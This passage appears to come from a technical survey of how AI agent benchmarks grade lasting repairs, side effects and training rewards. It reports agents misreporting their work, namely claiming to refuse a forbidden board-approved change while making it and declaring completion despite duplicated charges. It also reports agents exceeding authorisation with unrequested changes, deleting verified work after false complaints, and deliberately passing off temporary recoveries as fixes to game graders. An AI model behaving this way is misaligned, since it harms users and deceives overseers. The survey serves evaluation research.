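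These counts are approximate. The gate results imply 1,861 failures rather than 1,948, and they include only 246 trials that failed the outcome gate alone, while the analysis of complete repairs below has 340. The discrepancies are too small to change the main finding, but they make small differences between categories unreliable.

### When the correct repair is not enough

Fu and colleagues had a reference solution of a few actions for each task. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, the agent carried out all the actions in the solution, but only 966 of those trials (59%) passed. Of the trials in which the agent did not carry out all the actions, 5.5% passed.

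Of the 672 trials that failed despite the full fix, 340 failed only on the outcome gate. In some of these, the repair was still taking effect when the agent declared it complete, for example because a queue was still emptying. More often, the fault had left damage that the agent needed to clear, such as a backlog or inconsistent records. Most of these services never returned to healthy limits during the graded period, so the trials would still have failed if the measurement had been taken slightly later.

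Another 329 failed a safety check, mostly because of something else the agent had changed. In 145 of them, the agent had moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it had correctly enlarged a pool of database connections but then raised it past the permitted maximum, much like the coding agents that overwrote a correct patch.

Agents that left the repair alone passed more often:

| What the agent did after the full fix | Trials | Passed |
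|---|---|---|
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made a further change | 931 | 53.0% |
| Declared completion within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared completion after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared completion after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

These comparisons are observational, so they do not show that further changes caused the failures. An agent that still sees errors has good reason to wait and try something else, while one whose service has recovered can stop at once. Trials that were already going badly would therefore have more changes and later declarations, even if the changes did no harm.

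Fu and colleagues partly address this by comparing trials of the same task. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared completion within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that took five minutes or more, by 20 points on average. This rules out the explanation that hard tasks take longer, but trials of the same task could still differ in other ways, such as a backlog that grew larger in one than in another. To measure the effect of further changes, an evaluator could stop a random half of the agents immediately after the full fix and compare their pass rate with that of the rest.

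The advice to stop early also has a limit, since hundreds of agents failed by declaring completion before the service was healthy. Fu and colleagues recommend checking the service under load and otherwise leaving the repair alone. More reasoning helped only slightly. Among the eight models with five reasoning levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

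Some agents may deliberately settle for a temporary recovery. Fu and colleagues had a language model review the trials for reward hacking, and their examples of the most serious category include intentionally substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix. The models they tried as reviewers sometimes disagreed, so the frequency of this behaviour is uncertain. An evaluator can fail such a repair without knowing the agent's intention, because a restart or a repeat of the trigger will show that the repair doesn't last.

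### Durability and clean-up in InfraBench

InfraBench covers a wider range of infrastructure, with tasks such as restoring power to physical machines and repairing databases. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent program on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. Their framework has four stages: checking the result immediately, monitoring the system under sustained load or with repeated probes, restarting the relevant part, and checking for anything the agent should have removed. Not every task includes every stage.

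Gao and colleagues sorted the individual checks by what they test:

| Type of check | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: does the repaired system work? | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: does the repair survive a restart or a reapplied configuration? | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| Clean-up: has the agent removed what was left over? | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

The three sets of checks come from different mixtures of tasks, and the clean-up checks come from only two tasks, so the drop from 91.5% to 38.9% does not show one group of repairs shrinking over time. A repair that failed a clean-up check may have had no durability check.

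One of those two tasks recreates an incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity did not match the record in a shared registry, and users could not reach their data. Strong agents corrected the record and restored access, passing 14 of the 15 checks, but left the incident marked as open. Only one of the 54 clean-up results on this task was a pass. In the other task, which concerned a scheduler for a computing cluster, agents passed 188 of 432 clean-up checks by removing leftover packages or correcting outdated limits.

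How much such leftovers matter depends on the system. An open incident marker does not stop users from reaching their data, though it could send an engineer to investigate a fault that no longer exists. An outdated limit could interfere with later work. Reporting clean-up separately, as Gao and colleagues do, lets readers judge a leftover marker differently from a service that crashes after a restart, whereas a single pass mark would treat them alike.

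Agents could miss hidden settings even when the system looked healthy. In one storage task, the agent made the visible repairs but left a limit on recovery speed in place for individual devices. Of the 18 combinations, 15 left hidden entries of this kind in at least one attempt. Gao and colleagues attribute such failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success without checking what else the job required.

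### SREGym and SRE-Marathon

SREGym, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, has 90 problems. When the agent submits its repair, the evaluator checks whether the fault is gone and the system has recovered, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed. This is a stronger test than checking whether an alert has cleared. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark that relies on alerts, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the application.

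SREGym's general rule does not specify how long a recovery must last. Clark and colleagues say that a metastable failure needs a check that keeps observing the system, to distinguish recovery from relapse, but they give no duration. SREGym's repair success rates, from 40.4% to 78.5%, therefore do not show how many services would have stayed healthy for another three minutes or survived a restart. Fu and colleagues compared eight earlier benchmarks in which agents can make changes and found that only InfraBench rechecked the result after a wait or restart.

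*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires the recovery to last. The agent looks after a live application for an hour while about 60 faults arrive, often several at once. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. A repair normally counts only if the agent acted on an affected service and the fault's symptom then disappeared and stayed away until the benchmark removed the fault. The agent therefore gets no credit for restarting a service if the symptom returns before then.

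This rule separates the agent's work from the benchmark's own clean-up, but it also means that the sooner the agent repairs a fault, the longer the repair has to last. In one successful case, the agent returned a service to its previous version at minute 65. The symptom had cleared by minute 70, and the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72, so the recovery had to last only about two minutes.

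No agent in the main comparison repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. That figure mostly reflects the difficulty of working quickly on overlapping faults, not how often repairs failed later. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried three other changes before the right one, which left only about two minutes, too little time for the repair to take effect. Tian and colleagues do not report how many repairs worked briefly and then failed, so an evaluator can't compare the result with Incident-Arena's 782.

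| Benchmark | How long must the recovery last? | Restart test? | Trigger fired again? | Clean-up check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | No general duration given | None described | None described | No separate check |
| SRE-Marathon | Until the benchmark removes the fault | No | No | No separate check |
| InfraBench | Varies; some tasks have no such test | On some tasks | Planned | On two tasks |
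| Incident-Arena | 180 seconds under load | Yes, or the trigger | Yes, or a restart | Remaining damage and protected data |

### What a finite run can prove

No test of limited length can prove that a repair is permanent, because a service that has run for a year may still fail tomorrow. A failure doesn't prove that the service will keep failing either, because it may come back and then stay up for good. By contrast, one healthy reading is enough to prove that the service was up at some point.

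*Linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, makes these differences exact. In this language, $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always". If "up" means that the service is healthy, then $\mathsf{F}\,\text{up}$ means that it is healthy at some point and $\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$ means that it is healthy throughout. Someone who asks for a lasting repair wants $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$, or "eventually always up", which means that from some moment on the service stays healthy.

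| Goal, over an unlimited future | Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy at some point | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{up}$ | Yes | No |
| Healthy throughout | $\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$ | No | Yes |
| Healthy from some point on | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$ | No | No |
| Healthy for the first 100 steps | 100 conditions, one per step | Yes | Yes |

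An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by applying the formula only to the recorded run. Logicians have a version of the language for this purpose. As *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) sets out, "always" then means at every remaining position up to the end of the sequence. For a run with states $s_0, \dots, s_T$ and goal check $g$, "eventually always" becomes

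$$\text{there is an } i \le T \text{ such that } g(s_j) = 1 \text{ for every } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } T$$

If the goal holds in the last state, choosing $i = T$ satisfies the condition. If it does not hold there, no choice of $i$ works, because every stretch that runs to the end includes the last state. So on a finite run,

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,g \iff g(s_T) = 1$$

This is the same as success at end. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) notes the same kind of simplification, in which a nested temporal condition on a finite sequence reduces to a condition on the last state. So when the evaluator applies the formula for a lasting repair to a recording that stops, the formula no longer requires the repair to be permanent.

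Reversing the operators gives $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{up}$, "always eventually up", meaning that however often the service fails, it always comes back. A service that forever crashes and restarts every minute satisfies this formula but not "eventually always up". On a finite run, both formulas are true exactly when the service is up in the last state, so a single check at the end cannot distinguish a repaired service from one that is between crashes.

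### Which goals an agent can learn with guarantees

The same problem affects training. Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning want a guarantee that, after enough practice, it will do nearly as well as possible. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) determines which goals written in temporal logic allow such a guarantee.

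They used a standard definition called *probably approximately correct* learning. The developer chooses a margin $\epsilon$ and a risk $\delta$. The algorithm must then find, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a way of acting whose chance of meeting the goal is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The practice it needs may grow only moderately (polynomially) with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the environment. The guarantee must hold in every environment with finitely many states and actions, even where important events are very rare.

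They prove that a goal is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*. A goal is finitary if, for some fixed number $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run settle whether the run meets it. "Healthy for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually always healthy" isn't. Neither is "eventually healthy" without a deadline, because a run that hasn't succeeded yet might still do so.

Yang, Littman and Carbin explain the difficulty with two environments that look identical at first. In each, the agent can choose between two actions. One leads to the goal with probability $p$ at each attempt, the other leads to a permanent dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has seen at least one of these rare events, it can only guess. The number of samples $N$ it needs satisfies

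$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With a 10% risk of failure, this is at least 161 samples when $p = 0.01$ and about 16,100 when $p = 0.0001$. The developer does not know $p$, and it could be even smaller, so no fixed amount of practice is enough for every environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin also found in experiments with existing learning algorithms that the practice required rose steeply as they made $p$ smaller.

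The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every environment. Agents may still learn to make lasting repairs, and additional knowledge can restore a guarantee. If the developer knows that every possible event has a probability of at least 0.01, for example, there is a limit to how long the agent can go without learning about the important ones. Developers can also choose a finitary goal, such as "restore the service within 60 minutes and keep it healthy for the next 30". The guarantee would then cover only those 90 minutes.

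### Choosing and reporting a hold window

An evaluator faces a similar problem with rare relapses. Suppose that a badly repaired service fails again at a constant average rate, with a mean time to failure of $m$. The probability that a hold window of length $d$ catches the relapse is

$$1 - e^{-d/m}$$

| Mean time until the service fails again | Caught in 3 minutes | Caught in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
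| 1 minute | 95.0% | Almost 100% |
| 10 minutes | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 4.9% | 63.2% |
| 1 day | 0.2% | 4.1% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a relapse, the monitoring window must be about three times the mean time to failure. A three-minute window like Incident-Arena's therefore catches most repairs that fail within about a minute but misses most that last an hour. A service that fails once a day on average would require a three-day wait after every run.

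An evaluator who knows what could undo the repair may be able to trigger it instead of waiting for it. If a maintenance job runs every night, the evaluator can start it by hand. If a setting may not have been saved, a restart will reveal the problem in minutes. The hold window then needs to cover only the events the evaluator cannot trigger early, and at least one full cycle of normal traffic. A window that covers only the quiet part of the cycle would miss any fault that appears at peak traffic.

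A longer window also makes good repairs more likely to fail the test by chance. Suppose a healthy service has a 0.1% chance per minute of briefly exceeding its limits. About 0.3% of good repairs would fail a three-minute window, but 5.8% would fail a one-hour window. The evaluator can estimate this error rate by running the reference fix many times with the proposed window. If too many of those runs fail, it may be better to allow a small share of bad readings than to shorten the test. A longer window also adds running time. Over 3,000 trials, Incident-Arena's three-minute window takes 150 hours, while a one-hour window would take 3,000 hours.

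The task designer also has to decide when the window starts. If it starts when the agent declares completion, a correct repair that needs another minute to take effect will fail. A grace period would let that repair pass, but it would also reward an agent that declared completion without checking whether the service had recovered. If the task allows a grace period, the instructions should specify its length, and the evaluator should still record whether the service was healthy when the agent declared completion. The evaluator can then tell whether a later failure was a relapse or the service had never recovered.

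Evaluators should report when the window started, how long it lasted, the load, how often they took readings and how many bad readings they allowed. They should also report whether they restarted anything or repeated the trigger. They should write "The service stayed within its normal limits for 180 seconds under load and its settings survived one restart" rather than "the repair was durable", which is too vague for readers to assess.

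The evaluator should apply the tests to the same runs and report how many still pass after each one. For instance, of 100 runs that were healthy when the agent stopped, 90 might stay healthy under load, 75 of those survive a restart, and 70 of those withstand the trigger. Readers could then see that the restart exposed the most temporary repairs, which InfraBench's separate pass rates don't show.

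Even a perfect result supports only a limited claim. If 100 repaired services all stay healthy for three minutes, the evaluator has observed 300 minutes without a relapse. Assuming the services share a constant failure rate, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one failure per 100 minutes. Services that fail every two hours on average could still produce this result.

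## Counting damage done before and after the goal is met

An agent can meet its goal, keep it met until the end and still do damage elsewhere. A goal check misses this damage because it covers only the part of the state named in the goal. In one task in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent must request money from each colleague who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct solution sends three payment requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last request, so one colleague received two for the same dinner. The benchmark's tests passed the run because they matched requests to people but did not count the requests.

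In software engineering, a program's *postcondition* is the change it must make, and its *frame condition* is the requirement that everything else stay the same. Abrich edited correct runs on AppWorld and WorkArena to violate one or the other. The two benchmarks rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted value was already the default. The benchmarks were much worse at detecting extra changes. AppWorld passed a duplicated action in all six tasks built from two templates, and WorkArena passed all 36 runs that filled in a form field the task had not mentioned. Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results show that the checkers can miss these errors but not how often agents make them.

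WorkArena has a safeguard against extra form entries. A script in the web page raises a flag when an unrelated field changes, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the check after every entry, it caught the extra entry in every run where that entry came first. It still passed all eight runs in which the extra entry was a text or reference field filled in just before submission.

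### Comparing the whole state

To check the frame condition, an evaluator can copy the whole database before and after the run and list every record that the agent added, deleted or modified. Let $\Delta(s_0, s_T)$ be that list, $R$ the changes that the task requires, and $P$ the larger set of changes that it permits, including harmless ones such as a new "last updated" time. The run passes if

$$R \subseteq \Delta(s_0, s_T) \subseteq P$$

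The left half is the ordinary goal check. The right half fails any run with a change that the task does not permit.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply this rule to 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a single correct version in 507 business cases, as τ-bench does. A single correct version is simpler to write, but an agent that finishes in a different, equally good state is marked as failing. A list of permitted changes can allow for several good end states, but only those the designer foresaw.

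Patching individual gaps takes less work but is less complete. Abrich added one test to each of the two faulty AppWorld templates to count the new records. The patched versions rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed an older run in which the agent had added songs to a queue, as asked, and then started playing music.

Even a complete comparison of the starting and final states misses any change that the agent reversed before finishing, and some effects fall outside the database. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state: a complete record of it exists, the person or agent responsible can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting the stored copy of a sent email therefore doesn't restore the earlier state, because the recipient has already received the message. Pysklo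 and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas, so their comparison could not show that moving a meeting had alerted every guest.

Undoing a change doesn't supply the permission it needed beforehand either. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested agents on a change to a company's systems that required a board's approval. One family of models made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, so an agent's own account can be just as misleading as the final state. An evaluator therefore needs both the final state and the record of actions. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a language model that inspected only the state with one that read only the record. The first caught 33 of 127 harms that the second missed, and the second caught 10 that the first missed.

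### How SABench decides what was authorised

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unrequested changes during ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs. The requests are harmless, but the task environments contain traps, such as two emails with the same subject or a meeting that belongs to a recurring series.

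A program without any language model scores each run in three steps:

1. It extracts every successful action that changed something, and records the tool, the type of action, the item and fields affected, and whether anyone outside the organisation could see the result.
2. It replays those actions on a copy of the starting state and runs the goal check.
3. It removes every action that the task authorises. Anything left over is an unauthorised change.

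If $W$ is the set of actions that changed something, the last step is

$$\text{unauthorised changes} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

The task's designers write $A_{\text{explicit}}$ in advance. $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains one exception, which lets an agent mark an email as read if it also does something else with that email, such as replying.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's email complaining about a slow service. That reply is the only authorised action. Four of the eleven models also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same problem, so they met the goal but made an unauthorised change.

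Some users would welcome that comment, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 actions without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and that majority matched the program's verdict on 72.

Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%.

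Most of the 12.8% comes from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, which account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and made an unauthorised change. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two of them. The agent should ask which one the user means, so these tasks have no goal conditions and every run automatically counts as having met the goal. Any change the agent makes before asking is unauthorised. On the 156 clear tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) made an unauthorised change.

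Agents did something extra in about one in 25 successful runs on clear requests, and they acted without asking 38.8% of the time on ambiguous ones. The designers built traps into the tasks, so neither figure estimates the rate in an ordinary office.

SABench checks the agent's actions, so it counts an unauthorised change even if the agent later reverses it. But its formula compares sets, which contain each item only once, so it would count no unauthorised changes if an agent sent the authorised reply twice.

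### Actions that happen twice

Agents often repeat an action because a request timed out and they can't tell whether it took effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this in 25,930 episodes with nine models. The agents used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and Li introduced faults such as lost confirmations.

Li's evaluator keeps a ledger of every effect that actually occurred. Suppose the task requires an effect $n$ times. Let $x$ be the number of times it occurred during the episode, and $\ell$ the number of those effects still in place at the end. Apart from a check for damage to unrelated records, the two scores are

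$$\text{task success: } \ell \ge n \qquad\qquad \text{exactly-once success: } \ell \ge n \text{ and } x \le n$$

If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, then $n = 1$, $x = 2$ and $\ell = 1$. The run passes on task success but fails on exactly-once success, because Li still counts the refunded charge as a charge.

How often agents duplicated an action depended on the fault. When the action had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, checking didn't help, because the agent found nothing and sent a second request before the first one arrived. This caused duplicates in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered the same request twice, the agent saw no error, and the rate was 74%.

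In those last two cases, the fix is mostly up to the service, which can accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets it recognise and ignore a repeated request. Offering keys for every such action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. An evaluator can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had one.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined naturally occurring failures in recorded AppWorld runs, selecting cases in which an agent's code crashed after some of its actions had taken effect and the agent then carried on. They estimate that the agent did further harm in 24.6% of these cases (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%). Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an effect, 4 deleted the user's data and 6 made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

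A simple rule that searches for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm, so searching for repeated calls is not enough.

The damage was still there at the end of 49 of 51 harmful recoveries. This count covers the whole sample, including cases where Trofimov and Novikov could not confirm that the crashed code had changed anything. Comparing copies of the starting and final states would catch most of the damage, provided the copies included every relevant table. Trofimov and Novikov's copies left out some affected tables, so they at first labelled seven cases harmless.

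### Correct work that agents damage when someone complains

Work on a task often continues after the first success because the user returns with a complaint, which may be wrong. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such complaints in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. They ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, on their 365-task benchmark, CAVE-Bench.

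Every scored run reaches a verified correct state before the work is blamed for a problem. In some tasks the agent inherits finished work with notes that support it, and in others it does the work and checks it in the same session. The agent then reads a claim, in a message or a project file, that the work caused a later problem, with no indication of what to change. It can see evidence that the work is sound, but the facts that would show whether the claim is true are on a system it cannot reach. It should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

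Mao and colleagues measure harm by replaying a fixed list of events on the final state:

$$H = \frac{\text{events that fail}}{\text{all events}}$$

$H$ is zero before the accusation. In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a connection problem. The replay attempts 60 secure connections to the site, which all succeed if the certificate setting is in place and all fail if the agent has removed it. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting even though it had recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that the deletion would disable secure connections.

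The share of runs with any damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Every scored run had reached the correct state, so success once is 100% for all 14 models. Damaged runs don't count toward success at end, which is 87.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 39.9% for MiniMax-M2.7.

Agents protected work they had just built and checked only slightly better than work they inherited. Mao and colleagues conclude that agents defend fresh work less well, because they made less use of the evidence for it. But average harm, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 1.08 points lower on fresh work, which doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

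Mao and colleagues tested simple safeguards on two models in four agent programs. Without any safeguard, 41.9% of runs caused damage. Instructing the agent to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be accepting blame without evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

All the accusations in the benchmark are false, however, so an agent that ignored every complaint would cause no damage and look ideal, much like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench's refusal tasks. The safeguards might also make agents slower to fix real faults. Including some justified complaints would show whether an agent can tell them from false ones, and Mao and colleagues say their design allows for this.

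### Separating side effects by time

Damage before the first success and damage after it call for different remedies. An agent that does harm on the way to the goal needs a safer route, while a better decision about when to stop could have prevented harm done after the goal was met.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's review meeting from 10:00 to 11:00. The agent takes the six actions below and then stops.

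| Step | What the agent does | Goal met? | Does success once detect the harm? | Does success at end? | Does comparing the first and last states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletes Wednesday's team lunch by mistake | No | No | No | No, because step 3 reverses it |
| 2 | Moves Thursday's review to 11:00 | Yes | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| 3 | Restores the team lunch | Yes | No harm | No harm | No harm |
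| 4 | Emails a client about the new time | Yes | No | No | Only if the copies include sent mail |
| 5 | Moves next week's review as well | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | Moves Thursday's review back to 10:00 | No | No | Yes | Yes, because the required change is missing |

Success once passes the run at step 2. Success at end fails it only because of step 6, and would otherwise pass it despite the stray email and the wrongly moved meeting.

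With a third copy of the state, saved when the goal check first passes, an evaluator can tell whether damage happened before or after that point. The lunch is in the starting copy but missing at step 2, so the agent deleted it before the first success. Next week's review changed between step 2 and the end, so the agent moved it afterwards. Comparing only the first and last states would miss the deletion. Even with the third copy, the evaluator needs the record of actions to find a change that the agent made and reversed between two copies.

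Ending the run at step 2 would have prevented the last three mistakes, but the team lunch would have stayed deleted. When an evaluator ends episodes at the first success, as Meta-World's sample code does, the agent cannot undo damage it did earlier.

Abrich's duplicate payment request and all the harm in CAVE-Bench come after the goal is met, while the extra WorkArena entries come before the agent submits the form. SABench's rates combine damage from both periods. They also include 85 runs in which the agent made an unauthorised change and missed the goal. An evaluator should count such runs separately, because the goal was never met and so the damage can't be sorted into before and after. Damage that existed before the agent started also needs its own category. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) reports it separately from damage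 the agent adds.

### Whether harm should fail the run

Agent-Diff gives a task a score of zero if there is any unexplained change, no matter how much of the work is correct. Incident-Arena also fails repairs that include a forbidden change. The case for this is that the user receives the whole result, so someone who asked for a refund and got it, but also had their subscription cancelled, would not call the job done. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such a run a "corrupt success" and argues for rejecting it, because averaging can let a high completion rate make up for the violations.

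A single pass rate loses information, though. SABench's results for five models show how much:

| Model | Met the goal | Met the goal with no unauthorised change | Made an unauthorised change, whether or not it met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 85.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 81.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 81.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 81.1% | 5.5% |
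| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 67.7% | 23.9% |

Counting harmful runs as failures separates DeepSeek V3.2 from GPT-5.4, which the goal rate alone does not do. But it also puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 level with GPT-5.4 and just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unauthorised changes more than twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rule gives the same score to an agent that gives up without causing harm and one that emails the wrong customer.

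The rule also depends on what counts as harm. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports 175 trials that passed every final numerical check, but 162 of them deviated in some other way, such as a missing phase or the wrong number of calls. If any deviation failed the run, only 13 would pass, and the score would be a poor measure of the damage agents do.

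Separate reporting lets the evaluator distinguish a stray comment from a deleted record. Khurdi grades damage by severity and labels harmless failures separately from damaging ones. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports violations as counts, so that usefulness cannot offset them in a combined score. Separate figures also show both the damage a safeguard prevents and the drop in goal completion it causes, while a completion score would show only the drop. When SABench's agents were instructed to ask before risky changes, three models made 52% to 71% fewer unauthorised changes, and their goal rates fell by 13 to 17 points.

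When harm is reported separately from completion, people who rank agents by completion can ignore it. A reasonable compromise is to fail a run if the agent does something that the task explicitly forbids or that nobody can undo, and to report lesser changes separately. The evaluator should publish the harm rate over all runs, including those in which the agent missed the goal.

An evaluator who runs each task only once can't learn much about any single task from that rate. On the approval task, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of Khurdi's 32 runs. At that frequency, a single run would show no damage about 84% of the time, and an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

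## Writing a training reward that does not pay for passing through the goal

A scoring rule that credits brief visits to the goal inflates the score, but a training reward with the same flaw can teach the agent to make them, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour gets the most reward. Before training, the developer therefore has to work out which behaviour that is.

### Four rewards for the same two runs

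Suppose a phone agent has ten steps to turn on Bluetooth, which is off at the start. In run A, the agent presses the toggle at step 1 and then leaves it alone. In run B, it presses the toggle at every step, so Bluetooth turns on at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and turns off again at the step after each. The table compares four rewards of one point each.

| What earns a point | Run A | Run B | Best-paid behaviour |
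|---|---|---|---|
| The first entry into the goal | 1 | 1 | Reach the goal, then do anything |
| Every entry | 1 | 5 | Leave and re-enter as often as possible |
| Every step in the goal | 10 | 5 | Arrive early, stay, and keep the episode going |
| The last state, if it meets the goal | 1 | 0 | Be in the goal when the episode ends |

Rewarding only the first entry into the goal state uses the success-once measure as the training reward. The agent gets the same reward whether it stays in the goal state or presses the toggle again and leaves, so training does nothing to remove a habit of pressing it again. Rewarding every entry is worse, because it makes that habit the best strategy.

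Rewarding every step in the goal favours run A, but it can rank runs differently from success at end. An agent that turns Bluetooth on at step 1 and off at step 10 gets 9 points, while an agent that turns it on at step 8 and leaves it on gets only 3. This reward also discourages stopping. An agent that presses the toggle once and then uses its stop action gets 2 points for its two steps in the goal, but it would get 10 if it waited until time ran out.

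A reward based only on the last state matches success at end exactly, but it gives the agent just one number after ten actions. The 0 for run B doesn't distinguish the first press, which was right, from the last, which was wrong.

### The cost of sparse feedback

A reward that arrives only at the end can make learning much slower. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) uses a small maze where the algorithm calculates the value of each position backwards from the goal, one step per round. The goal was eight steps from the start, so the algorithm needed eight rounds to find a route. Adding rewards at checkpoints no more than three steps apart reduced this to three rounds.

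They also trained an agent to play a small version of Pacman, which it wins by eating every food pellet before a ghost catches it. The agent received 10 points for a win and -10 for a loss. The table shows how often the agent won after different amounts of training.

| Points per pellet | Points per step survived | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
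| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Points for pellets sped up learning and did no harm, because Pacman can eat each pellet only once. Without intermediate rewards, the agent eventually played almost as well, but it had learned next to nothing after 1,000 episodes. When the agent could earn points at every step for surviving, it learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating.

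Sparse rewards are also a problem for language models. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the model several times on the same task and reinforces the runs that scored above the group's average. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO and rewards only completed tasks. If every run in a group gets the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that group.

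Suppose an agent reaches the goal at some point in 20% of its runs but is still there at the end in only 2%. If runs are grouped in eights and the reward depends on the last state, all eight runs earn zero in 85% of groups, compared with 17% if the reward is for first entry. A developer may therefore be tempted to reward first entry just because it gives the agent something to learn from.

### Charging for leaving the goal

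A developer who penalizes the agent for leaving the goal can give it feedback during the run without rewarding repeated visits. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not penalizing it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the reward on one half of the circle and lost nothing on the other.

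Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle on a short line of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100. A bonus of 3 for each move right makes a move right worth +2 and a move left worth −1. Going right and then left earns 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time does best by going back and forth. If each move left also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

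This is an example of *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put on a mathematical footing. "Shaping" means adding rewards that guide the agent while it learns. The developer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

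$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

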